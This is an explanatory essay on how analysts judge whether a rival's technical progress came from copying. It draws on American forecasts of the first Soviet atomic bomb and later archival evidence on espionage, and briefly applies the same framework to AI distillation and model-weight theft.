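# Judging whether a rival's AI progress is copied or home-grown: the Cold War record and what it implies

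## What it means to say a rival copied its technology

Technology transfer is the movement of know-how or equipment from one country to another, whether legal or illegal, open or secret. Countries that industrialised late owe part of their growth to it. It becomes an intelligence problem when the receiving country is a military rival, because the rival's government has little reason to admit how much of a new weapon or machine came from abroad. During the Cold War, American analysts had to judge how much Soviet bombs, rockets, computers and spacecraft relied on foreign technology. American officials must now make the same judgement about Chinese artificial intelligence.

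The need for an answer usually comes with a surprise. A result appears earlier than the forecasts allowed, as the first Soviet atomic test did in 1949, and someone has to tell a president or a legislature why. "They copied it" is the quickest explanation and is often true in part. But it bundles together four questions that can have quite different answers:

- Did something cross the border?
- Did the rival use it?
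- How much time did it save?
- Could the rival's progress continue if the flow stopped?

Three nuclear programmes show how much the answers can differ. According to press reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb design in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two weapons. Pakistan apparently copied the device, yet Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, judged that the gift did very little to speed up the Pakistani bomb. Libya negotiated with the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan for a complete system for making nuclear weapons. Dennis argued that if the system had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to assemble a weapon. By contrast, British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, and Britain went on to build a bomb even after an American law of 1946 cut off their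 access.

Official wording can blur the questions. In 1984 the Director of Central Intelligence, then head of the American intelligence agencies, issued a top-secret assessment titled *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union*. According to the assessment, several Soviet space systems had "benefited greatly from, if not actually copied," Western ones. That phrase could describe anything from reading a published specification to duplicating a computer.

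### The channels

Hanson, in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*, sorted the channels by whether the technology's owner takes part. He called the purchase of machinery or licences "negotiable", since it needs a willing seller. Industrial espionage and reverse engineering are "non-negotiable". In reverse engineering, engineers work back from a single foreign machine to a design they can produce themselves.

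The American agencies drew up a longer list in 1984. They listed ordinary trade, scientific exchanges, conferences and open publications as legal channels. The illegal channels were spying and two kinds of diversion, in which a trader evades export controls to get goods to a forbidden buyer or a civilian customer secretly passes an import to a military plant. The agencies had identified some 300 companies, operating from 30 countries, in this illegal trade. They estimated that legal Soviet purchases of Western machinery and other technology since 1970 came to about $50 billion.

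In 1984 the agencies judged that spying had probably mattered more per item than any other channel, but that Soviet spies had obtained only a "modest amount" of classified and company-owned space technology. Open publications were the largest source. Well over half of the aerospace material that the Soviet intelligence services collected was unclassified, so a document in a spy agency's files is weak evidence of theft. The ranking applies to space technology, a field in which NASA published a great deal, and the agencies conceded that the effect of espionage is hard to gauge.

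Experts can carry knowledge too. Dennis cited reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, to teach the manufacture of electronics for fast-acting detonators. Such hiring seems to be rarer than governments feared after the Soviet collapse. Carrigan (2007) found in *Learning to build the bomb* that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own graduates abroad to train and then brought them home. For example, five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

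The last channel is simply knowing that a thing can be done. When President Roosevelt approved American work on an atomic bomb in October 1941, nobody had yet produced a chain reaction in uranium. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago did so in December 1942, and every later programme started with that doubt removed. The effect can also be political. The American agencies believed that published proof that a system was feasible had helped Soviet engineers overcome resistance to new ideas among their own leaders and in the design bureaus. Export controls cannot stop this knowledge from spreading once the first test or product is public.

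### Why copying takes skill

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that some of what a weapons designer knows is tacit, meaning that trained people have it but words, equations and diagrams do not convey it. Learning to ride a bicycle from written instructions is hard for the same reason. A spy who photographs a blueprint therefore does not acquire the judgement of the person who drew it.

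Carrigan recounts that Iran had all the materials it needed to build uranium centrifuges, yet a significant number of the machines went out of balance and disintegrated. Engineers eventually found that technicians, who had not been told to wear fabric gloves, had assembled the parts with bare hands. The traces of sweat and skin they left were enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute.

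Sharing every secret does not guarantee success either. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952 and gave its designers access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, and one did not even bring down the tower that held the device. The designers failed partly because they were trying new materials and methods, but Dennis also blamed their inexperience. Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, also from 1995, the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original.

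To profit from foreign knowledge, a country needs absorptive capacity, the skill and industry to turn acquired know-how into a working product. The term comes from research on companies. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm's ability to recognise, assimilate and apply outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows. The need for this capacity complicates the intelligence analyst's job, because successful copying is itself evidence of home-grown capability.

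Skill also protects against bad information. Fuchs passed on what he knew of the hydrogen bomb, and nearly all of it turned out to be wrong. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote, in a memorandum quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), that a Soviet programme built on that information must have failed just as the American one had.

### How the same terms apply to an AI model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. A computer gives the function some text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this over trillions of fragments for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further on selected examples and by reinforcement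 learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to good answers. They therefore need chips, data and a recipe, and much of the recipe is know-how that engineers gain by running experiments.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends many questions to a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, separates two uses. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and can then also use the teacher's internal calculations. In what the association calls adversarial distillation, an outsider sees only the answers and often breaks the teacher's terms of use to collect them. How good the student becomes depends partly on how many answers its developer obtains and how much computing power is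 available to train on them. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry responded to American accusations by calling distillation a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Stealing a model's weights, by contrast, gives the thief the complete model at once, with no training to do. Someone who steals a research method learns a better way to make a model but still has to make it. The three routes therefore differ in how much work they leave the recipient and in what the recipient can do later.

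| Route | What the recipient gets | What the recipient must still supply | If access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A teacher model's answers | A student model, chips, training skill | Keeps the student, gets no answers from newer teachers |
| Theft of weights | A finished model | Chips to run it | Keeps the model, which grows outdated |
| Theft of a method | A training recipe | Chips, data, engineers | Can go on using the recipe |

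Published papers and openly released model weights are legal counterparts of the last two rows. Copying a weights file also avoids the difficulty that defeated the centrifuge assemblers, because a digital copy is exact. The recipient faces that difficulty again when trying to build the next model.

### Time saved

The best measure of how much a transfer helped a programme is the time it saved, which is the difference between when the country would have reached a result without the transfer and when it did reach it. Analysts can observe only the actual date, because the other is hypothetical.

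It is easy to mistake the size of a surprise for time saved. Let F be the date that analysts forecast for a rival working alone, A the actual date, and U the date on which the rival would have succeeded unaided. Then

F − A = (F − U) + (U − A).

The left side of the equation is the surprise. On the right, F − U is how much analysts underrated the rival's own ability, and U − A is the time saved by copying. Suppose the forecast was 1990 and the result came in 1986. If the rival would have managed alone by 1989, copying explains three of the four years. If it would have managed alone by 1987, copying explains only one. The surprise is four years in both cases, so analysts cannot tell from it alone how much was due to copying.

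Copying can save a country almost no time, as Dennis thought was the case in Pakistan, and a misleading document can delay it. The time saved by each piece of copied technology also doesn't simply add up. If a country is waiting for its first plutonium, receiving a finished bomb design a year early may not bring its first test forward at all.

Estimates of the money saved by copying tend to be more specific than estimates of the time saved. The United States published heat measurements from two space shuttle flights in June 1982, and NASA estimated that they could save the Soviet Union the equivalent of $750 million in research. For development time, the agencies gave no figure, only the phrase "considerably reduce". *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, also gave no figure when it claimed "significantly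 shorter" development timelines for the companies it named. In a remark quoted by Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress but did not say how large a part.

Scholars disagree about whether imitation generally saves much time. One common view is that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can close the gap cheaply by free riding on the leader's research. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) reject this view for modern weapons. They note that Imperial Germany could build a match for the British battleship Dreadnought, while China struggled to bring its jet fighters up to American standards, because the technology had become so much more complex. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated this argument in the same journal, in *Military-Technological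 Imitation and Rising Powers*.

### Two ways to be wrong

An analyst who credits too much of a rival's progress to copying underrates the rival's skill. Policymakers then rely on secrecy and export controls, expecting the rival to stall once the leaks are closed. If the rival had the skill all along, the controls delay it less than promised, and its next result is another surprise. The controls also meet resistance at home. The American agencies reported in 1984 that Western scientists strongly opposed limits on exchanges with Soviet colleagues.

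A government that underestimates how much a rival has copied leaves the channels for copying open. It can also overestimate how well the rival would do without them, and may spend heavily to match a capability that would have faded once the flow stopped. Stopping the flow would not quickly show how much the rival depended on it, since the effects might not be visible until the next decade. The agencies estimated that five to ten years routinely passed between the Soviet acquisition of a critical technology and its appearance in a weapon, though they knew of recent cases that took two or three.

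Misjudging a rival's skill can mislead intelligence agencies even when copying is not in dispute, as the case of Iraq shows. Before the 1991 Gulf War, agencies apparently assumed that Iraqi engineers would begin where other nuclear states had left off. But the Iraqis were enriching uranium with calutrons, a type of electromagnetic machine used in the Second World War. Dennis held that misjudging their skill hampered understanding of the whole programme.

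### How agencies make a judgement, and how anyone can check it

An intelligence estimate is a formal written judgement by the US intelligence agencies about a foreign capability, often with a forecast. The 1984 space study is an example of how estimates were prepared at the time. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the intelligence offices of the State and Treasury departments prepared it with the intelligence chiefs of the four armed services, using information available up to 6 November. On 21 November a board of the agencies approved the text, and the Director of Central Intelligence issued it with the board's agreement "except as noted in the text", the standard wording for recording dissent. The key judgments and summary went into a separate first volume so that officials could read the conclusions without the evidence.

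When many agencies must approve a text, cautious phrasing can hide their disagreements. In 1976 the Director tried an alternative on behalf of a presidential advisory board: a group of outsiders, Team B, independently reviewed the data behind an estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Excerpts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) show that the group was asked to determine whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimate indicated, which is a narrower task than finding the most likely answer.

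A judgement can be checked years later only if it is specific. The 1984 estimate contains tables of dated forecasts by the Director of Central Intelligence. They give a high likelihood that a Soviet space shuttle system would fly for the first time between 1986 and 1988, and a low likelihood that a particle-beam defence against missiles would do so around 2000. Anyone can compare these forecasts with the launch record, but only a run of them shows whether the forecasters were any good. The estimate also acknowledges that spying could not remove all the uncertainty, because often "the Soviets are as uncertain as we are" about how their research would turn out.

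The old judgements also have to be public. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes a large collection of once-secret estimates on the Soviet Union, most of which the government declassified in 1993 and 1994. Evidence from the rival's side comes from archives, defectors and its later performance. Archives can show what arrived and who used it, though officials who collected foreign technology had an interest in exaggerating its value. Defectors provide evidence sooner, but usually know only one institute or project. A rival's later performance is the best guide to whether it could continue alone, provided the flow of foreign technology really did stop. To estimate how much time copying saved, historians have to rely on indirect evidence, such as when a country's own scientists were reaching the same ideas and what the people who did the work remembered.

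## American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb, 1946–1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American analysts had been forecasting the date for almost three years. They recorded their forecasts about twice a year, so historians can follow how they settled on a date nearly four years too late.

The Office of Reports and Estimates in the Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA in 1947, issued the first forecast on 31 October 1946. Its analysts gave the subject one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons. They expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but warned that such figures were "at best educated guesswork". From late 1947, an interagency committee with a CIA chairman prepared the forecasts. The CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, and Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*,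 traced the series of forecasts through declassified files.

| Forecast issued | Earliest date | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| January 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 (mid-1951 if the Soviets used only heavy water) | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
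| 20 September 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The forecast in the last row was written three weeks after the test. An American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust on 3 September, and by the middle of the month almost all the experts studying it were convinced that a bomb had exploded. According to Burr (2009), the CIA office that wrote the September memorandum was so detached from scientific intelligence that it repeated the old forecast date three days before President Truman announced the test.

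Steury remarked that the forecasts became "more precise but less accurate". The midpoint of the 1946 range was around the start of 1952. From 1948 the forecasts implied a date of mid-1953, a year and a half further from the actual date.

The analysts had become more confident, though they had little new information. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that nothing received since December called for a change in the argument. His analysts still had to project from American, British and Canadian experience. One of the few new items was a report that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947.

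### An American timetable for a Soviet programme

Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers. But open discussion of atomic research in the Soviet Union had ended when war broke out, and the Soviet interior ministry ran the bomb plants in secret. So the analysts looked instead at how long the Americans had taken at each stage.

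One way to make a bomb is to use plutonium, which a reactor produces from uranium through a controlled chain reaction. The Americans started their first small reactor in December 1942 and tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, about 31 months later. In a report of 1 June 1947, the analysts judged that the Soviets had, at best, a very small reactor like the first American one. They wrote that if, "in the worst case", Soviet progress matched the American rate, the first bomb could come no earlier than January 1950, 31 months after the report.

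This is an example of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will follow the same path and timetable as one's own country. Steury thought the American experience gave no valid timeline for the Soviet programme, but the dates suggest a more complicated answer. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by Lowenhaupt, one of the CIA's atomic analysts, dates the start of the first Soviet research reactor to Christmas Day 1946. Adding the American interval between first reactor and first test gives August 1949, the month of the Soviet test.

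The match may be partly luck, since stolen information would have sped up the Soviets and a weaker industry would have slowed them, but it still helps to locate the error. The analysts wrongly believed that the first Soviet reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, which Lowenhaupt called crucial to their earliest date for a test, mid-1950. This mistake is enough to explain why the test came ten months before that date. The other three years of error, from mid-1950 to mid-1953, came from expecting Soviet engineers to take more than twice as long as the Americans had.

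Mirror-imaging did more harm when the analysts tried to guess Soviet technical choices. American plants used magnesium to make uranium metal, so the analysts suspected that the Soviets would switch from calcium to magnesium, and they spent much effort looking for signs of the switch. Lowenhaupt later called the search a red herring "of our own devising".

The analysts also misjudged the type of reactor. Most early reactors needed a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Soviet purity standards were strict enough for graphite, and a heavy-water reactor could have used less pure uranium, which suggested that the Soviets were building a graphite reactor. Lowenhaupt supposed that the analysts missed this clue because the Americans had used the same very pure uranium in both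 types.

In July 1949 R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, wrote in a covering note that the new forecast was the first in which reliable intelligence "substantiates what were previously educated guesses". There was definite proof of a large heavy-water programme, and if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson added that there were not even "low grade rumors" of Soviet graphite of the necessary purity, though he did not rule out a graphite reactor. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. The heavy-water intelligence was accurate, but it led the analysts to consider a later date when the bomb was nearly ready.

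### Uranium and export controls

American analysts expected a slow Soviet programme mainly because of its uranium supply. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. High-grade ore contained at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 per cent. The United States and Britain had been buying control of foreign deposits since 1944. From April 1946 American officials also restricted exports of equipment that might help process uranium, such as vacuum pumps. In March 1948 the analysts assumed that these controls were working, and judged that a shortage of equipment kept Soviet atomic plants running close to capacity.

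Both assumptions were weak. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, though Western analysts had no direct evidence of this. Houghton points out that low-grade ore takes longer to refine but is good enough to start with. Goods also got past the export controls. Lowenhaupt's article *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes a group of buyers at the Soviet trading office in New York who bought about $3 million worth of goods between late 1946 and 1948, apparently for the atomic programme. These included the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium ore waste. In his later memoir, Lowenhaupt doubted that anyone could tell how much the controls had slowed the Soviets, but he was certain that they had forced Soviet and East European industry to make a wider range of products and so depend less on the West.

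In July 1948, after talking to geologists and reading further, the analysts raised their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. They also raised the maximum number of bombs they expected the Soviets to have by 1955, to 20 if the first came in 1953 and 50 if it came in 1950. They moved the earliest date for the first bomb from 1951 to mid-1950, but still did not expect one before 1953. If they expected a late bomb because uranium was short, the higher estimate of reserves should have made the expected date earlier too.

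British analysts also believed that Soviet uranium was scarce, but their forecast was two and a half years earlier than the American expected date. In July 1948 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which drew up assessments for the British government, forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, mainly on the basis of the limited uranium supply. That date was about 16 months too late, while the American expected date was 46 months too late.

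### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence against the uranium estimate came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 one of its engineers told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the order and put it at 30 tons a month. The calcium had to be so pure that the plant distilled it. American firms made three to five tons of calcium a year for all non-atomic uses. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of a less pure grade for radio tubes.

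When calcium is heated with a uranium compound, it takes up the fluorine or oxygen and leaves uranium metal, which is reactor fuel. The calcium has to be very pure because traces of boron and some other elements absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. In July 1947 a source inside the works supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. Nikolaus Riehl, whose team had made uranium metal for the German wartime programme, was making it there for the Soviets. Later that year an American laboratory tested samples of the calcium and found it quite adequate by American atomic standards.

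Thirty tons of calcium a month was enough to make 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts understood this, and wrote in their June 1947 report that the calcium seemed to indicate two plutonium-producing reactors. They then set the inference aside because they believed the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. At 60 tons a month, that supply would have lasted less than four years. They concluded that the programme was "not proceeding well", rather than that the Soviets had more ore than the surveys suggested.

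The two sets of figures still differed two years later. By mid-1949 the stockpile of 680 tons of distilled calcium could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal. Working from ore, the analysts thought 850 tons probable and 1,320 tons possible. They based their forecast on a single large reactor, though the calcium could have produced enough uranium for two.

Steury suggested that scientists used to hard data may have been uneasy with informants' reports. But the officers who collected those reports trusted them. In 1948 British and American intelligence planned to have an agent at Bitterfeld contaminate the calcium with a special form of boron to ruin Soviet uranium. Distillation stopped for a year, the agent grew afraid of discovery, and the Soviet test then made the plan pointless. Lowenhaupt blamed hubris, writing that it had not occurred to the analysts that the Soviets might be planning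 with full engineering information or that the American uranium figures might be too low.

Accepting the calcium evidence would not by itself have given analysts the right date, because tonnage is a better guide to a programme's size than to its timing. The first Soviet plutonium reactor had a capacity of 100 megawatts, not the 250 they had assumed, though total capacity may have reached 700 to 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s.

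The orders sent to Bitterfeld contained a better clue to the date. In November 1946 Soviet officials sent the plant purity limits taken straight from theory. The reactor in Moscow then started, and in February 1947 the officials replaced those limits with realistic ones. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to a smaller experiment that stopped short of a chain reaction. Lowenhaupt estimated that their guesses were six months late.

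### Spies, German scientists and published knowledge

The forecasters gave foreign help no weight because they believed the shortage of good ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from German scientists or from spying on the Manhattan Project. The British committee agreed. The logic was sound, but it made the whole forecast depend on the ore figures, and it meant the analysts didn't have to work out how much the foreign help had contributed.

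By the end of 1945, Western intelligence had established that well over a hundred German technicians were working on the Soviet programme around a few capable scientists. Analysts located several of the groups from intercepted letters and from scientists who had gone to the Soviet Union for job interviews and then fled west. Riehl's group, for example, was making uranium metal, and a group under the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz was working on separating isotopes. Analysts learned almost nothing from these sources about how close the Soviets were to a bomb.

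The analysts were wrong about espionage and slow to change their minds. Steury found that the CIA still believed in July 1950 that the Soviets had drawn no benefit from penetrating the Manhattan Project, about five months after Klaus Fuchs, the spy at Los Alamos, had confessed.

The American timetable also did not reflect what everyone had known since Hiroshima, that a bomb would work. In September 1945 some 300 scientists at Los Alamos advised the government not to use the American schedule as a guide to Soviet progress, because other countries could now skip much of the laboratory work. The month before, the United States had also published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project's science that left out the engineering details.

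### Explaining the surprise

Some officials at first doubted that there had been a bomb. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson thought a Soviet reactor had blown up, and an expert panel had to review the evidence. On 17 October 1949 Hillenkoetter told the congressional committee on atomic energy that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the forecasts. The committee's chairman then read out the forecasts, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Another senator asked how the Soviets could have found the best method without outside help.

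Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, privately gave Hillenkoetter a harsher verdict. He described an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" and made clear that he meant the ore estimates deduced from prewar geology.

Houghton counted six explanations that came up at the October hearing and circulated for years afterwards:

- The Smyth Report had given away the secret.
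- The Soviets had started before 1945.
- Spies had stolen the design.
- The Soviets had found uranium where the Americans had not looked, or had received it from the United States.
- They had saved time by ignoring safety.
- Captured German scientists had done the difficult work.

None of these explanations gave any credit to Soviet science. Houghton's central claim about the aftermath is that Americans seized on them because this let them keep thinking of the Soviet Union as backward.

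American uranium shipments explain the Soviet bomb less well than spying does. The uranium that American companies and officials allegedly sent to the Soviet Union during the war came to well under a ton, while Arneson's note put Soviet stocks in 1949 at no less than 1,325 tons of uranium oxide. The spies were real, and Houghton accepts that they supplied a great deal, but he argues that stolen information could not replace trained physicists or an industry able to build the plants.

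The forecasters gave espionage no weight, so mid-1953 was in effect their date for a Soviet programme working alone. The Soviets tested a bomb 46 months earlier. If spying saved them a year or two, as Burr put it, the forecast was still two to three years late because the forecasters underrated the Soviets.

Hillenkoetter did not make the mistake that Houghton describes. He warned the committee that to think Russian scientists were stupid would be "deluding ourselves". Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who had led the scientific search for a German bomb, made the opposite mistake. In December 1949 he wrote to the *New York Times* that the Russians had built their bomb "without any help from us or from captured Germans", but within two months Fuchs had confessed to passing them atomic secrets.

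### Low opinion or closed doors

Houghton also argued that the forecasts failed because American leaders thought Soviet science inferior, and so gave the subject low priority, and because they let the centralised wartime organisation for atomic intelligence break up after 1945. There is some evidence that the subject had low priority. Of about 80 estimates that the Office of Reports and Estimates wrote between 1946 and 1949, Steury found none devoted to the Soviet bomb.

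Reviewers were unconvinced by *The Nuclear Spies* (2019), the book Houghton based on his dissertation. In the *Book Review Roundtable* by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, Timothy McDonnell argued that access explained most of the difference between the wartime success against Germany and the failure against the Soviet Union. American teams learned the truth about the German programme by following an invading army into laboratories and questioning the scientists. They could not do that in Stalin's Soviet Union, which kept its nuclear plants in closed cities, whatever they thought of its physicists.

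Soviet secrecy explains why the analysts knew so little, but their low opinion of Soviet industry would better explain why their errors ran in one direction. Lack of information is a reason to give a wide range of dates, as they did in 1946. But they moved their expected date towards the late end of the range, and when the calcium implied a larger programme, they kept the lower figure.

Another reviewer, Joshua Rovner, argued that centralisation would have made no difference, because nobody in the government had a better estimate to pass upwards. Nancy Gallagher argued in her review that officials had pushed out the scientists who had better estimates. She singled out General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, who wanted to preserve the American monopoly and had told Congress that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. In June 1945 Groves had heard from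 the heads of the companies that built the project's plants, including the president of DuPont, who thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the one in Washington State, even with the basic plans.

That same month seven scientists at the University of Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, warned the Secretary of War that the Soviets might need only three or four years to build a bomb. They had no secret intelligence about the Soviet programme, but many American physicists had studied and worked alongside Soviet colleagues in Europe before the war and knew how good they were.

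## What archives and participants later showed about Soviet bombs and rockets

In 1949 American officials could only guess how much spies had helped the Soviet bomb-makers. In the late 1980s Soviet physicists began to talk to foreign visitors, and after the Soviet Union collapsed the Russian authorities released many of the project's papers. Historians can now see that foreign help mattered a good deal to the atomic bomb and far less to the hydrogen bomb. It helped start the rocket programme but did not produce Sputnik.

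### What the spies supplied

The first important document, a British report by a group of physicists called the MAUD committee, reached Moscow in October 1941. It concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, which has a raised share of the easily split form uranium-235, would be enough for a bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Stanford historian David Holloway said Soviet officials did nothing with the report for almost a year because they were trying to keep the German army out of Moscow, and because Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that information this good was a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who soon took charge of it, read the report that autumn and judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet scientists had supposed.

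The most valuable information came later, from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs told the Soviets that some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously, which they had not known because they had no plutonium to measure. The neutrons this releases can start the chain reaction too early and ruin the explosion. The Americans solved this with implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium very quickly, and Fuchs seems to have described that design in detail. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, also credit two other Los Alamos spies, Ted Hall and David Greenglass. Shortly before the Americans tested the bomb in July 1945, sketches of it, including a cross-section, began to reach Yuli Khariton, who became the chief Soviet bomb designer.

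### What Soviet scientists still had to do

By Khariton's account, which Higgins reported in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, the sketches came without all the calculations behind them. Khariton's group therefore repeated the American calculations, partly to make sure that the drawings were not disinformation.

They could do this because they already knew the subject. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction, but the German invasion prevented their paper from being published. They had started from a published article by Rudolf Peierls, who had himself built on it in the work that led to Britain's bomb project. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, traces the expertise further back. Soviet physicists held international conferences on nuclear physics from 1933 and built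 Europe's first cyclotron, a particle accelerator, at the Radium Institute in Leningrad. Several of them, including Khariton, had trained in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge in the 1920s. The Soviet Union had therefore followed the pattern that Carrigan found in other successful nuclear states.

Uranium was the larger problem. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. According to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working on the project by 1951, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospecting and mining inside the Soviet Union. American forecasters were right that ore was the programme's weak point, but they did not foresee that Stalin would put some 300,000 people to work finding and mining it.

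Uranium from Germany also sped up the Soviet bomb project. In May 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went there and found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton later said Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

The plants caused more delay. By Holloway's account, engineers had to shut down the first reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss that date, and then the date slipped again. The test came almost four years earlier than the CIA had expected. Kurchatov had seen the stolen documents and knew the state of every Soviet plant, but his date was still two years too early.

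### Why they copied

The first Soviet bomb was essentially the American plutonium design. Khariton's group had been working on its own design when the sketches arrived, and was reluctant to drop it. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in November 1945 to argue against following the Americans, whose approach he called "very long and expensive". Khariton and Kurchatov chose to copy the American bomb because it had already worked and they were under pressure to be quick.

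Fear was probably a factor as well. Beria did not trust his own scientists, and Khariton expected punishment if the test failed. Shortly after the 1949 test, Beria asked Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched the American tests in the Pacific in 1946, whether the Soviet explosion had looked the same.

Two years later the Soviets exploded a bomb of their own design, which Khariton described as much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful. Soviet physicists had copied the American design in 1949 because it was the safe option, but if analysts had been able to take apart that bomb, they might have inferred that the Soviets could do no better. Copying shows what a rival chose, and scientists who fear their superiors may choose to copy even when they have an alternative.

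### How much time spying saved

The published estimates of time saved run from six months to three years, and the people who made them knew very different amounts.

In a book excerpt published by Salon, a British visitor describes a January 1989 conversation with Georgi Flerov, one of the physicists who built the Soviet bomb. Flerov said that Fuchs and the other spies had saved the project one or two years at most. A few months later, on camera, he said eighteen months or two years. But he had never seen any of the stolen material and couldn't say how it had helped.

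Khariton, who had seen the American plans, told Higgins that they brought the test forward "by two or three years". Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, put the saving at one or perhaps two years but did not explain where the figure came from. In *Catching Fuchs*, a review of a Fuchs biography in History Today, Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador in Moscow, cited "one recent estimate" of six months to two years but did not say who made it.

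Adding each figure to August 1949 gives the date when the Soviets would have tested a bomb without spies, which can be compared with the American "most probable" date of mid-1953.

| Time saved | Who gave the figure | Date without spies | Months still left before mid-1953 | Share of the 46-month error that spying explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Braithwaite's unnamed source (low end) | February 1950 | 40 | 13% |
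| 1 year | Flerov; Hirsch and Mathews (low end) | August 1950 | 34 | 26% |
| 2 years | Flerov; Hirsch and Mathews; Braithwaite's source (high end); Khariton (low end) | August 1951 | 22 | 52% |
| 3 years | Khariton (high end) | August 1952 | 10 | 78% |

Even on Khariton's highest figure, spying leaves ten months of the error unexplained, and on all the other estimates it leaves at least 22.

The British forecast does much better on this test. The Joint Intelligence Committee expected a bomb by January 1951, within the range of August 1950 to August 1951 that Flerov's figures imply. If Flerov was right, the British had roughly the correct date for a programme without espionage, although they too had underestimated the uranium supply and may have been lucky.

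All of these estimates are less precise than they look in the table. The first test had to wait for plutonium, so the stolen design alone may have saved little time. But the spies also supplied information about reactors and uranium processing, which could have shortened the wait for plutonium. None of the published figures separates the time saved by the design from the time saved by this other information.

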